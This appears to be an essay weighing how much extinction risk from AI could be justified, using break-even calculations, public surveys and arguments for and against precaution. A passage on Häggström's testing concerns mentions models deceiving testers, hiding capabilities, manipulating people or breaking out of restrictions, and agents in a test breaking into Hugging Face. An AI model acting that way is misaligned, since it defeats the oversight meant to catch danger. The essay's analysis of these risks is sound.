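Extinction would cut everyone's life short, but AI that works well might extend lives. People who want to build it hope for cures for cancer and heart disease, slower ageing and much higher incomes. If they are right, AI would help the same people it endangers, which makes it more like a vaccine or an operation than a factory that pollutes other people's air. A vaccine dose has a break-even risk, at which its expected harm equals its expected benefit. Several researchers have calculated one for AI, and their answers range from about 1 in 100,000 to 97%.

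### The break-even risk in years of life

Suppose at first that only years of life matter. Let L₀ be the number of years a person can expect to live without advanced AI, L₁ the number if AI goes well, and p the probability that AI kills everyone at once. With AI, the person can expect (1 − p) × L₁ years. That is more than L₀ as long as p is below

p* = 1 − L₀/L₁.

The table applies this to two people who would each gain ten years.

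| | Younger person | Older person |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without AI | 60 | 10 |
| Years left if AI goes well | 70 | 20 |
| Break-even risk | 14% | 50% |
| Expected change at a 5% risk | +6.5 years | +9 years |
| Expected change at a 20% risk | −4 years | +6 years |

At a 5% risk, the median in one of the surveys of AI researchers, both people gain. Between 14% and 50%, their interests conflict. The younger person has the stronger complaint against going ahead, because she risks losing 60 years to gain ten, while the older person risks losing only ten. A child with 80 years left would have an even stronger complaint and a break-even risk of 11%.

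An ex ante contractualist also has to consider the older person's complaint against stopping. At a 20% risk, he would lose six expected years from stopping and the younger person would lose four from going ahead, so his complaint is stronger. The complaints are equal at about 22%. Someone who thinks imposing a risk needs more justification than withholding a benefit would set the limit lower, perhaps at her 14%.

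A health service can settle such a conflict over a vaccine by setting an age limit, as Britain did for AstraZeneca's. Everyone shares the risk of extinction from AI, so nobody can offer that gamble only to people over 70.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting a much larger risk. He considers only the interests of people now alive and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will soon die without it. He finds other writers' comparison of AI to Russian roulette misleading, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day from causes other than AI.

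In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the break-even risk would be 67%.

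The 97% depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though the bet is even under the simple formula. So he also tries models in which each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before. With a typical value from health economics for how quickly that worth declines, the break-even risk in the simple case falls only from 97% to about 93%. If the gain is 20 years, it falls from 33% to 26%.

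Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. On that view, a healthy 20-year-old would have 50 years to lose and almost nothing to gain from living past 70. He thinks people find this plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even so, in a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

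### What a year of delay costs

Nobody has to choose between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Waiting may give researchers time to make it safer, but people who die in the meantime will miss any cure it brings. To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that the risk of extinction starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. Each person has a yearly risk of death m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The delay that gives people the most expected years is

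t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

A negative result means that launching at once is best. With Bostrom's values of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁, the formula gives these delays.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Bostrom probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. To get an average of 40 more years of life from a constant risk of death, he has to assume that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. If the risk of extinction is now 5%, a year's delay is worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate only if it reduces that risk to about 2.6%, while at the actual death rate reducing it to 4.3% is enough.

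Delay would do less harm if the cure were more modest. If AI would add ten years to each life, the 62 million people who die during a year's delay would lose 620 million years in total. Extinction would take about 50 years from the average person, so the delay would make up for that loss if it cut the probability of extinction by 0.16 percentage points.

All this assumes that delay makes AI safer. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He would rather let safety tests decide the length of the pause than fix a date. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, computing power might build up and cause a dangerous rush when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might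 become permanent. He prefers that a leading company slow down while it is ahead of its rivals, but says any lead is now only a few months.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic on the online forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The critic added that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a count of their own remaining years leaves out both wishes.

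Bostrom says in his defence that he examines one consideration among several, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also points out that concern for others can favour faster AI development, since young people may not want their parents and grandparents to die waiting for its benefits. That is a fair reply about family ties, but it doesn't answer people who care about humanity continuing after their own deaths.

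### Running a risk for higher incomes

AI might make people richer without making them live much longer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for higher consumption alone. His basic model works as follows:

1. Every year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones says that he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.
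2. He measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. If a 40-year-old with 40 years left has a statistical life worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times an average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.
3. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption costs 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so using AI for another year is worthwhile.
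4. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Risk aversion | Best time to use AI | Consumption rises to | Total risk of extinction accepted |
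|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times its present level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, a year of AI would cost 12% of consumption and bring in 10%, so people in every row of the table should stop at once.

With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, without limit. With a risk aversion of 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, and the average American is already close to it. On Jones's figures for a risk aversion of 2, life today has a value of 6 and an infinitely rich life has a value of 7. If AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, and incomes would otherwise never grow, the break-even formula would put the highest risk worth taking at 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

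The argument for accepting a risk of extinction depends much more on AI medicine than on AI growth, because extra years of good life do not lose value as they add up the way extra wealth does. In a set of lecture slides, Jones (2025) reports that even people with a risk aversion of 3 should accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI would halve their risk of dying from everything else. The simple formula gives 50% for a doubling of remaining life. For wealth alone, he puts the limit at 2% or less for people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3.

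The basic model leaves out the option to wait for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended it to include pauses. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, the extended model showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Why the tolerable risk can fall below 1%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far lower limit than Jones. They imagine a benevolent planner who can either keep the economy growing at 1.75% a year or build an AI that takes over the economy's main decisions. Growth rises to 30% a year if the AI shares human goals, but everyone dies at once if it doesn't. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

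At a risk aversion of 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. They conclude that a planner with realistic preferences would refuse to build such an AI unless it was almost completely safe.

But risk aversion is only part of the explanation. Their results fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which, in their model, life is no better than death. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million, more than governments use as the value of an entire life. If we use Jones's value of six and keep the rest of their baseline, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The very low limit therefore requires that more consumption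 could hardly make people better off than they already are, which is hard to believe of the average American and harder still of the world's poor.

Discounting also has the strange effect that the same planner who rejects a 1% risk of immediate extinction would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as the deaths came at least 196 years later.

Growiec and Prettner also question an assumption that both models share. Jones argues in his slides that a person dies either from cancer or from AI, so only that person's total risk matters. This treats the risk of everyone dying together like the risk of people dying separately. Growiec and Prettner reply that humanity may reasonably accept less risk of extinction than individuals accept of their own deaths, because children can replace people who die separately but not a whole species. They suggest that evolution may have given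 people such preferences. Their model can represent these preferences only roughly, by changing the discount rate.

### Spending on safety

Even someone who thinks AI is worth a large risk should want to reduce that risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, also values a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per capita. If the risk falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

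Jones's full model supports spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI in most of the cases he tries, even without counting future generations. According to Stanford GSB (2026), this is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and the optimal amount exceeds 20% of national income in some scenarios. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of their national income, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19.

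The weak point is that nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety research would reduce the risk of extinction, whereas a scrubber removes a known share of a power station's sulphur dioxide.

Growiec and Prettner calculate that even a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The planner would mostly be giving up future wealth, because at 30% growth even the reduced consumption would return to today's level after about seven years.

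### Other dangers that AI might remove

AI could also save lives by preventing a different catastrophe. According to Häggström, Aaronson defends his "Faust parameter" of 2% by arguing that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity and that AI might save us from them.

If survival is all that matters, AI would have to remove about two percentage points of other risk to justify adding two of its own. Growiec and Prettner think humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and that nuclear and biological weapons might reduce this by a factor of ten or a hundred. If humanity can expect to last 3,000 years without AI, the risk of extinction from other causes over the next 75 years is about 2.5%, and AI would have to remove most of it. If humanity can expect to last 30,000 years, the risk is only 0.25%, so even removing all of it would fall far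 short of justifying Aaronson's 2%. AI could also add to these dangers, for example by helping someone design a deadly virus. Aaronson's limit is easier to defend if longer and richer lives count as well.

### Who would receive the gains

These models mostly describe an average person who receives an average share of the benefits. In Jones's basic model, population size makes no difference because everyone has the same gains and risks. But someone who gains nothing from AI has a break-even risk of zero, and is like a person who lives downwind of a factory and never buys its products. If the two people in the first example each had only a 50% chance of receiving the ten extra years, the younger person's break-even risk would fall from 14% to 8%, and the older person's from 50% to 33%.

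Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but leaves this out of his analysis. Growiec and Prettner warn that many people could be worse off even with an AI that aims at human welfare. An AI that maximised average consumption might ignore the poor, while one that maximised only the welfare of the worst-off would take from everyone else until all had the same.

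The gains may also come too late for the people who seem to need them most. New treatments usually have to pass long trials and then take years to reach poor countries. If a cure takes ten years to arrive, someone with five years left to live bears the full risk of extinction and gains no extra life.

If the benefits reached everyone, poor people would have more reason than rich people to accept the risk. Under Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a total risk of about 11%, the average American would accept 4%, and someone with twice the average would accept none. Bostrom similarly thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner, and that giving priority to the worst-off would make the optimal delay shorter.

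The people who decide are mostly rich, so by this reasoning they should be among the most cautious. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and company heads who may make the decision are instead unusually willing to gamble with human survival, or feel that competition forces them to. These leaders may also expect a larger than average share of the gains. Binder (2021) modelled when to release advanced AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

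## Surveys and experiments: which risks of death people accept

Researchers can use economic models to calculate how much risk would be in people's interest, given assumptions about what people value. They can also look at the risks people already take, or ask people which risks they would accept. People's answers show what they would agree to and which features of a risk they notice, but not whether their reactions are reasonable. The answers are least reliable when the probabilities are very small.

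### Chosen and imposed risks

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk*, tried to infer which risks people accept from what they already do. He assumed that society had found an acceptable balance between the benefits and dangers of technology through trial and error. If so, comparing an activity's death rate with its economic benefits shows how much danger people accept for a given gain. His best-known conclusion is that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from equally beneficial ones that others impose on them.

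Deaths from air pollution are hard to reconcile with Starr's account of acceptable risk. Polluted air kills about seven times as many people as traffic, though hardly anyone chooses to breathe it. Either burning fuel is far more valuable than driving, or the deaths continue for some reason other than public acceptance. Starr recognised that authorities and dogma influence which imposed risks the public accepts.

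In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought the current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance between risk and benefit.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans:

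1. One group of 33 people ranked the 30 items by their risk of death, and the other 42 ranked them by their benefit to society. Each person gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as much.
2. Everyone said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. They could also say that it could be riskier.
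3. Everyone rated each risk on nine seven-point scales, such as whether people choose it and whether they dread it.

The table gives average scores for four of the items.

| | Vaccinations | Motor vehicles | Electric power | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 20 | 50 | 33 | 64 |
| Benefit | 70 | 60 | 86 | 58 |
| Chosen (1) or imposed (7) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Uncontrollable (1) or controllable (7) | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
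| New (1) or old (7) | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Calmly accepted (1) or dreaded (7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The list did not include air pollution. The closest item was electric power, but the instructions gave electrocution and the dangers of coal mining as examples of its risks and did not mention smoke.

Participants put vaccines and cars in the right order but greatly underestimated the difference. They judged cars two and a half times as risky as vaccines, but on the rough estimates given earlier, American traffic kills over 1,000 times as many people. They also rated cars above the midpoint for killing many people at once, although most fatal crashes kill only one or two. Perhaps some participants were thinking of total deaths and so confused diffuse risks with shared ones.

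The nine scales largely reduce to two. The first is dread, which is high for risks that people find uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to be fatal. The second is how unknown a risk is, which is high for risks that are new, poorly understood or slow to do harm. Participants judged activities to be riskier the more dreaded they were and safer the more unknown they were, and the two effects were about equally strong. The unknown activities presumably seemed safer because the list also included handguns, smoking and cars, which everyone knows to be deadly. When Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed all nine scales together, activities that people felt able to control also came out as riskier, contrary to the usual view that control is reassuring. With only 30 items and nine overlapping scales, a different list could easily have given a different result.

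Participants also thought scientists understood the risk of vaccines far better than the people taking them did, and this gap was wider than for any other item. A health service might therefore reassure people more by explaining what scientists know than by making a very safe vaccine slightly safer.

Participants also said that cars would have to be about five to eight times safer to be acceptable. Many of them presumably drove, so using a technology doesn't mean accepting its dangers. The exact figures aren't very reliable, though, since the same people wanted skiing to be about seven to twelve times safer but were almost content with the risk of smoking.

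People would probably rate extinction by AI much like nuclear power, because it is new, imposed on them, hard to control and would kill everyone at once. In 2013 people rated nuclear power as much less "unknown" than in 1978, but it was still the most dreaded item on the list. People may therefore keep dreading AI after they get used to it.

### Dying together or separately

Most experiments suggest that people would rather risk one catastrophe than have many separate deaths with the same expected toll, although dread might seem to imply the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. They classify 13 as showing that people accept the more catastrophic option, three as showing that people avoid it, and three as mixed. The three that show avoidance include the study by Hammerton and colleagues, whose participants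 mostly preferred one certain death to independent risks.

In the most famous experiment, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Under one, 400 people would certainly die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both programmes had 400 expected deaths, and 78% of participants chose the gamble. But when the experimenters described the same programmes by the number of people saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. Dozens of later studies have found the same effect of wording.

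Baruch Fischhoff varied the number of deaths and their probability, always describing the outcomes as deaths. Each time, at least 70% of his participants chose the gamble. Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned several hundred students, who also accepted the more catastrophic option. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) gave lay people and hazard experts choices involving between one and 100 deaths, and neither group was averse to larger accidents. Many government agencies nevertheless give large accidents extra weight because they assume the public wants them to.

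These participants may have been avoiding certain deaths rather than welcoming catastrophe, since a gamble offers a chance that everybody lives. If the same preference held for the whole world, people would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of extinction than let 8,000 people die for certain.

Most of the experiments tested risks very different from human extinction. They usually involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, though a few went as high as 20,000 or 100,000, and in the disease problem the chance that everyone at risk would die was two in three. Recent experience can also affect people's answers. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara found that participants chose differently after seeing different patterns of death tolls from past events. Cass Sunstein's entry on Rheinberger and Treich's list goes up to 200 million deaths, and it too points towards accepting catastrophe. Sunstein thinks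 people often neglect dangers that are very unlikely but very harmful. Someone who treats a one-in-a-million chance as zero will choose the catastrophic option without having decided that the catastrophe is tolerable.

### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that most people underestimate how much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose nearly everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by describing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying.

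Someone who counts only deaths will choose the first step, because four times as many people die in it as in the second. But a person who thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because it also ends humanity's future, will choose the second. Schubert and colleagues tried five versions of the question. The table shows the share of people who chose the second step in each.

| Version | 1,251 Britons | 855 Americans | 196 Oxford students |
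|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

(The totals cover all the versions, so each percentage comes from a much smaller group. Only 65 students, for example, answered the first one.)

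Without a prompt, most people seem to object to human extinction mainly because of the people it would kill. When zebras die out instead, people think less about the individual deaths, and more of them notice that a species has ended. The American result for sterilisation could be due to chance.

It is harder to say which answer people would give after careful thought. Schubert and colleagues suspect that more of them would find extinction uniquely bad, partly because people who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to do so. But the reminder gave considerations on only one side, and some participants may have taken it as a hint. Nobody can check the assumption of a happy future, either. The question was also put to 71 people who considered reducing such risks the most important cause. Of those who answered the unprompted version, 86% chose the second step, so people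 who work on extinction find this answer obvious when the public does not.

### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, repeated a simpler part of the earlier work, but not the comparison with near-extinction. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of people said that extinction within about a century would be bad, compared with 78% in the earlier American study.

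Researchers asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, but the same people's median estimates of the actual risk were only 5% and 15%. The questions covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war.

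These thresholds are not the risks that people would accept, because a voter can want the government to spend heavily on preventing a 5% risk and still put hospitals first. The American participants thought that a median of 11% of the world's income should go towards preventing extinction, and estimated that only 2% does now.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When asked only about extinction, 63% of Americans surveyed agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. Another 251 ranked it among eight issues and placed it sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above reducing car crashes, which came last.

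In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and other causes. Coleman and colleagues then ran an experiment with 568 other Americans, teaching some of them to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The lesson hardly affected the threshold, but it lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, even though it wasn't meant to teach them how likely extinction is.

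When one earlier question halves the risk people say they would accept, a government can't use their answers to determine whether the public would accept a 5% risk or only a 2% one. Their answers would probably be even less reliable for a risk of one in a million, which few people can distinguish from one in 100,000 without help.

### Opinions about AI

Surveys about AI often measure something other than how much risk people would accept, such as whether they are aware of the risk. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts those who mention AI, robots or computers, but not those who write only "technology". The share of the American public was 24% in the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) and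 34% in a later update. People who list AI without being prompted have probably thought about it before, but they may still consider extinction very unlikely or think the benefits are worth the risk.

Audiences at events about AI are an even poorer guide to what the public would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people who attended the Harvard event gave a median risk of 70% afterwards, assuming AI development continues unimpeded. They had chosen to attend a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose co-author Nate Soares is also one of the survey's two authors.

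To find out what risk people would accept, a survey would have to specify what they would get in return. Someone might accept a 1% risk of extinction for a cure for cancer but refuse it for better office software. The survey would also have to specify a time period and who else would benefit. A question about slowing AI down should mention what people would lose by waiting, or it will overstate support for delay. Reversing the order of the questions for half the sample would show how firm the answers are.

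Even a good survey could record the public's overreaction to a risk. *Risk within reason* argues that society worries too much about vivid but unlikely dangers, and about new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while doing too little about cars and diet. Whether that criticism applies to AI depends on how likely extinction is, which a survey of the public can't determine.

Public opinion may also be changing quickly. Axios describes an online panic in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to the odds of catastrophe that people in the field routinely discuss. It reports that millions of people had not known about those discussions. Their earlier use of AI is therefore poor evidence that they accepted the risk.

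## Arguments for and against greater precaution about AI

Opinion surveys can't show how much precaution about AI is justified, so the case has to rest on arguments. A common argument is that anyone who tolerates traffic and vaccination has already given up the main moral objection to AI.

### What ordinary risks show

Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, even at a substantial risk of extinction. Decker thinks it is hard to oppose AGI on the grounds that nobody may endanger others and not be a hypocrite, because everyday acts endanger others too. A person driving to work may run somebody over, and a person who stops to chat may pass on the flu. He concludes that putting others at risk can't be wrong in itself. In his view, an opponent who answers that AI's risk is larger has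 "acceded to consequentialism", the theory that only the results of an act make it right or wrong.

In a similar online argument, one participant imagined a machine with a 49% chance of killing him and a 51% chance of making him immortal. He said that anyone who pointed it at him without permission would be committing a terrible crime, and that the heads of AI companies were doing the same to everybody. Another participant replied that vaccines sometimes kill too, and that people who cannot meaningfully consent often receive them.

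These examples refute a rule against ever imposing a risk of death without permission, but few opponents of AI need a rule that strict. A parent agrees to a vaccine on the child's behalf, and the vaccine normally removes far more risk from the child than it adds. A regulator has also checked the vaccine and can withdraw it. Drivers need licences, must obey speed limits and accept similar risks from one another. Someone who injected other people's children with an untested drug could not defend himself by pointing to vaccination, even if he expected the drug to help them.

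Decker is right that the size of the risk matters under this reply. Someone who opposes AI at a 5% risk of extinction should be willing to reconsider at one in a billion, and nobody can measure which is closer to the truth. But only a consequentialist thinks that results are all that matters. Suppose a surgeon performs the same operation, with a 5% risk of death, on two similar patients and asks only one of them first. The risks and expected benefits are equal, yet the surgeon wrongs the patient who wasn't asked. Ex ante contractualists also use probabilities without adding up different people's losses. People who give this reply therefore accept that the size of a risk matters, but they don't have to accept that cost-benefit analysis should settle the question.

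Decker also argues that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that were coming anyway. The same is true of every death from traffic, vaccines and smoke. A child killed by a car would have died eventually, but she loses the years in between. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person and prevent anyone from being born later. Decker sets future people aside because the slightest change in the moment of conception would produce somebody else. A reader replied under his post that if only people now alive count, then bringing their deaths forward is very serious, and the people who might one day spread across the galaxy with AI's help add nothing to the case for building it.

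He is more convincing when he says that most people alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. But no company can promise them immortality, and someone who would accept the bargain might still prefer to wait for a safer version.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström starts from traffic too and reaches the opposite conclusion. In his example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and you would refuse. Häggström compares the driver's choice with the one OpenAI faced in August 2025, when it was about to release its model GPT-5, and finds three main differences. The risk in the taxi is known, only four lives are at stake, and the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström thinks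 each difference gives OpenAI more reason for restraint than the driver has.

The example is less fair to the benefits. Someone with 40 years left has about 21 million minutes to lose, so saving five of them is worth a risk of about 1 in 4 million at most. If AI would add ten years to that person's life, the break-even risk would be 20%. Häggström's taxi and Bostrom's heart surgery lead to opposite advice largely because one saves minutes and the other saves years. The taxi is the better comparison for most single releases, which bring people somewhat better software a few months sooner. Surgery is the better comparison for a finished superintelligence that can cure diseases. (GPT-5 did come out, and humanity survived, but a driver who takes a 1% risk also gets across 99 times in 100.)

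Häggström wants collective consent, not a veto for every person, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Speed limits come fairly close to this standard, since elected governments set them and opponents can campaign to reverse them, as in Wales. The standard is harder to meet for AI, because even a perfect American election would include only about 4% of the people at risk.

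He also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show before a release that the risk is small. Vaccine makers already have a similar duty. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that such a duty can mean meeting an agreed standard rather than proving absolute safety. The duty also gives companies a reason to look for dangers, which they may prefer not to do if their product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

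Häggström doubts that AI companies can meet any serious standard with their present tests. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter in use. A model able to deceive its testers might hide what it can do, so they can trust the results only if they already know that it won't. Running the model to test it is also dangerous if it can manipulate people or break out of its restrictions. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports this last concern, because the agents responsible were taking part in a test. Vaccine trials also miss rare dangers, but a vaccine, unlike an AI model, cannot change its behavior because it is being tested.

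In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI preparing for AI smarter than its makers, says nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He thinks the benefits might have to be ten times the harms, to allow for errors in the calculation. He also says a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test. For eight billion people, the same chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, about as many as air pollution causes in a year.

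Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer. He puts mathematical proof first, though he considers it impossible for AI, followed by a solid theory that gives precise estimates, such as physicists had for nuclear reactions. Below these he places safety arguments that scientists broadly accept and have tested, then extensive tests that fail to find dangerous abilities, and finally "vibes". He would not accept a model whose makers had stopped one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because they could not know how many similar faults remained.

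### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A road death is as final for the victim as extinction would be, but a government can still reverse its policy because the survivors learn from the deaths. American authorities suspended RotaShield and British advisers restricted AstraZeneca's vaccine by age after learning in this way. Suppose that a higher speed limit kills an extra 100 people a year and the government takes three years to notice and restore the old one. The mistake kills 300 people, whose families can receive compensation, but nobody in the fourth year. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from the first failure.

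The Australian Treasury lecture puts the difference into the formula that economists use for society's total welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt.

u(c_t) is the welfare people get from their consumption c_t at time t, and the term before it gives less weight to later times. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards, and E means the average over possible futures. A war or a depression lowers c_t for some years, while extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently.

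This is a good reason to look harder for dangers before releasing an AI system than carmakers need to before releasing a car. It doesn't show how likely extinction is, and it applies only to systems that could cause it. The break-in at Hugging Face was an ordinary mistake that people were still around to investigate.

Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little. A government that has banned something harmless can lift the ban, although that will not bring back people who died waiting for a cure. This favours waiting when the evidence is evenly balanced, provided that a temporary ban does not become permanent.

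### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for activities whose harm stays local. They would forbid an activity whose harm could spread across the world and cause ruin, unless its supporters could show with near-certainty that it was safe. They define ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover.

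One argument for greater precaution is that small risks add up. If an activity carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin each time, the total risk is 9.5% after 1,000 repetitions and one half after about 6,900. With endless repetition, ruin is certain unless the risk shrinks fast enough. If one AI release carried a 1% risk and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2%. The argument shows why each generation of AI needs to be a good deal safer than the last, but not that every risk of ruin should be avoided.

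Taleb and colleagues also argue that harm which lasts forever is infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. This would forbid almost everything, since, as Häggström remarks, even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Refusing to build AI also leaves some chance of extinction, perhaps from a pandemic that AI could have stopped. If both choices have an infinite expected harm, comparing them can't show which is better. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That record may justify ignoring the risk from crossing a street, but there is no such record for engineered viruses or nuclear war.

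The distinction Taleb and colleagues draw between local and global harm is more useful. Traffic and most vaccination belong under ordinary risk management, because the deaths are largely independent and researchers can count them. Taleb and colleagues also include small amounts of nuclear power, and small amounts of pollution because they argue that its harm grows faster than the dose. The Medicare evidence on fine particles doesn't fit that reasoning, since the death rate rose even at low levels, but a society can still recover from those deaths.

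AI has most of their warning signs: people engineered it recently, copies can spread worldwide, and its effects on different places are connected. But they argue that the same is true of genetically modified crops, which already made up almost 90% of American maize when they wrote. Their test is whether harm could spread globally, and it doesn't require an account of how that harm would kill everyone. Because the test gives the same answer for maize and superintelligence, it is of little help in deciding which needs more caution.

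### Conditions for a defensible principle

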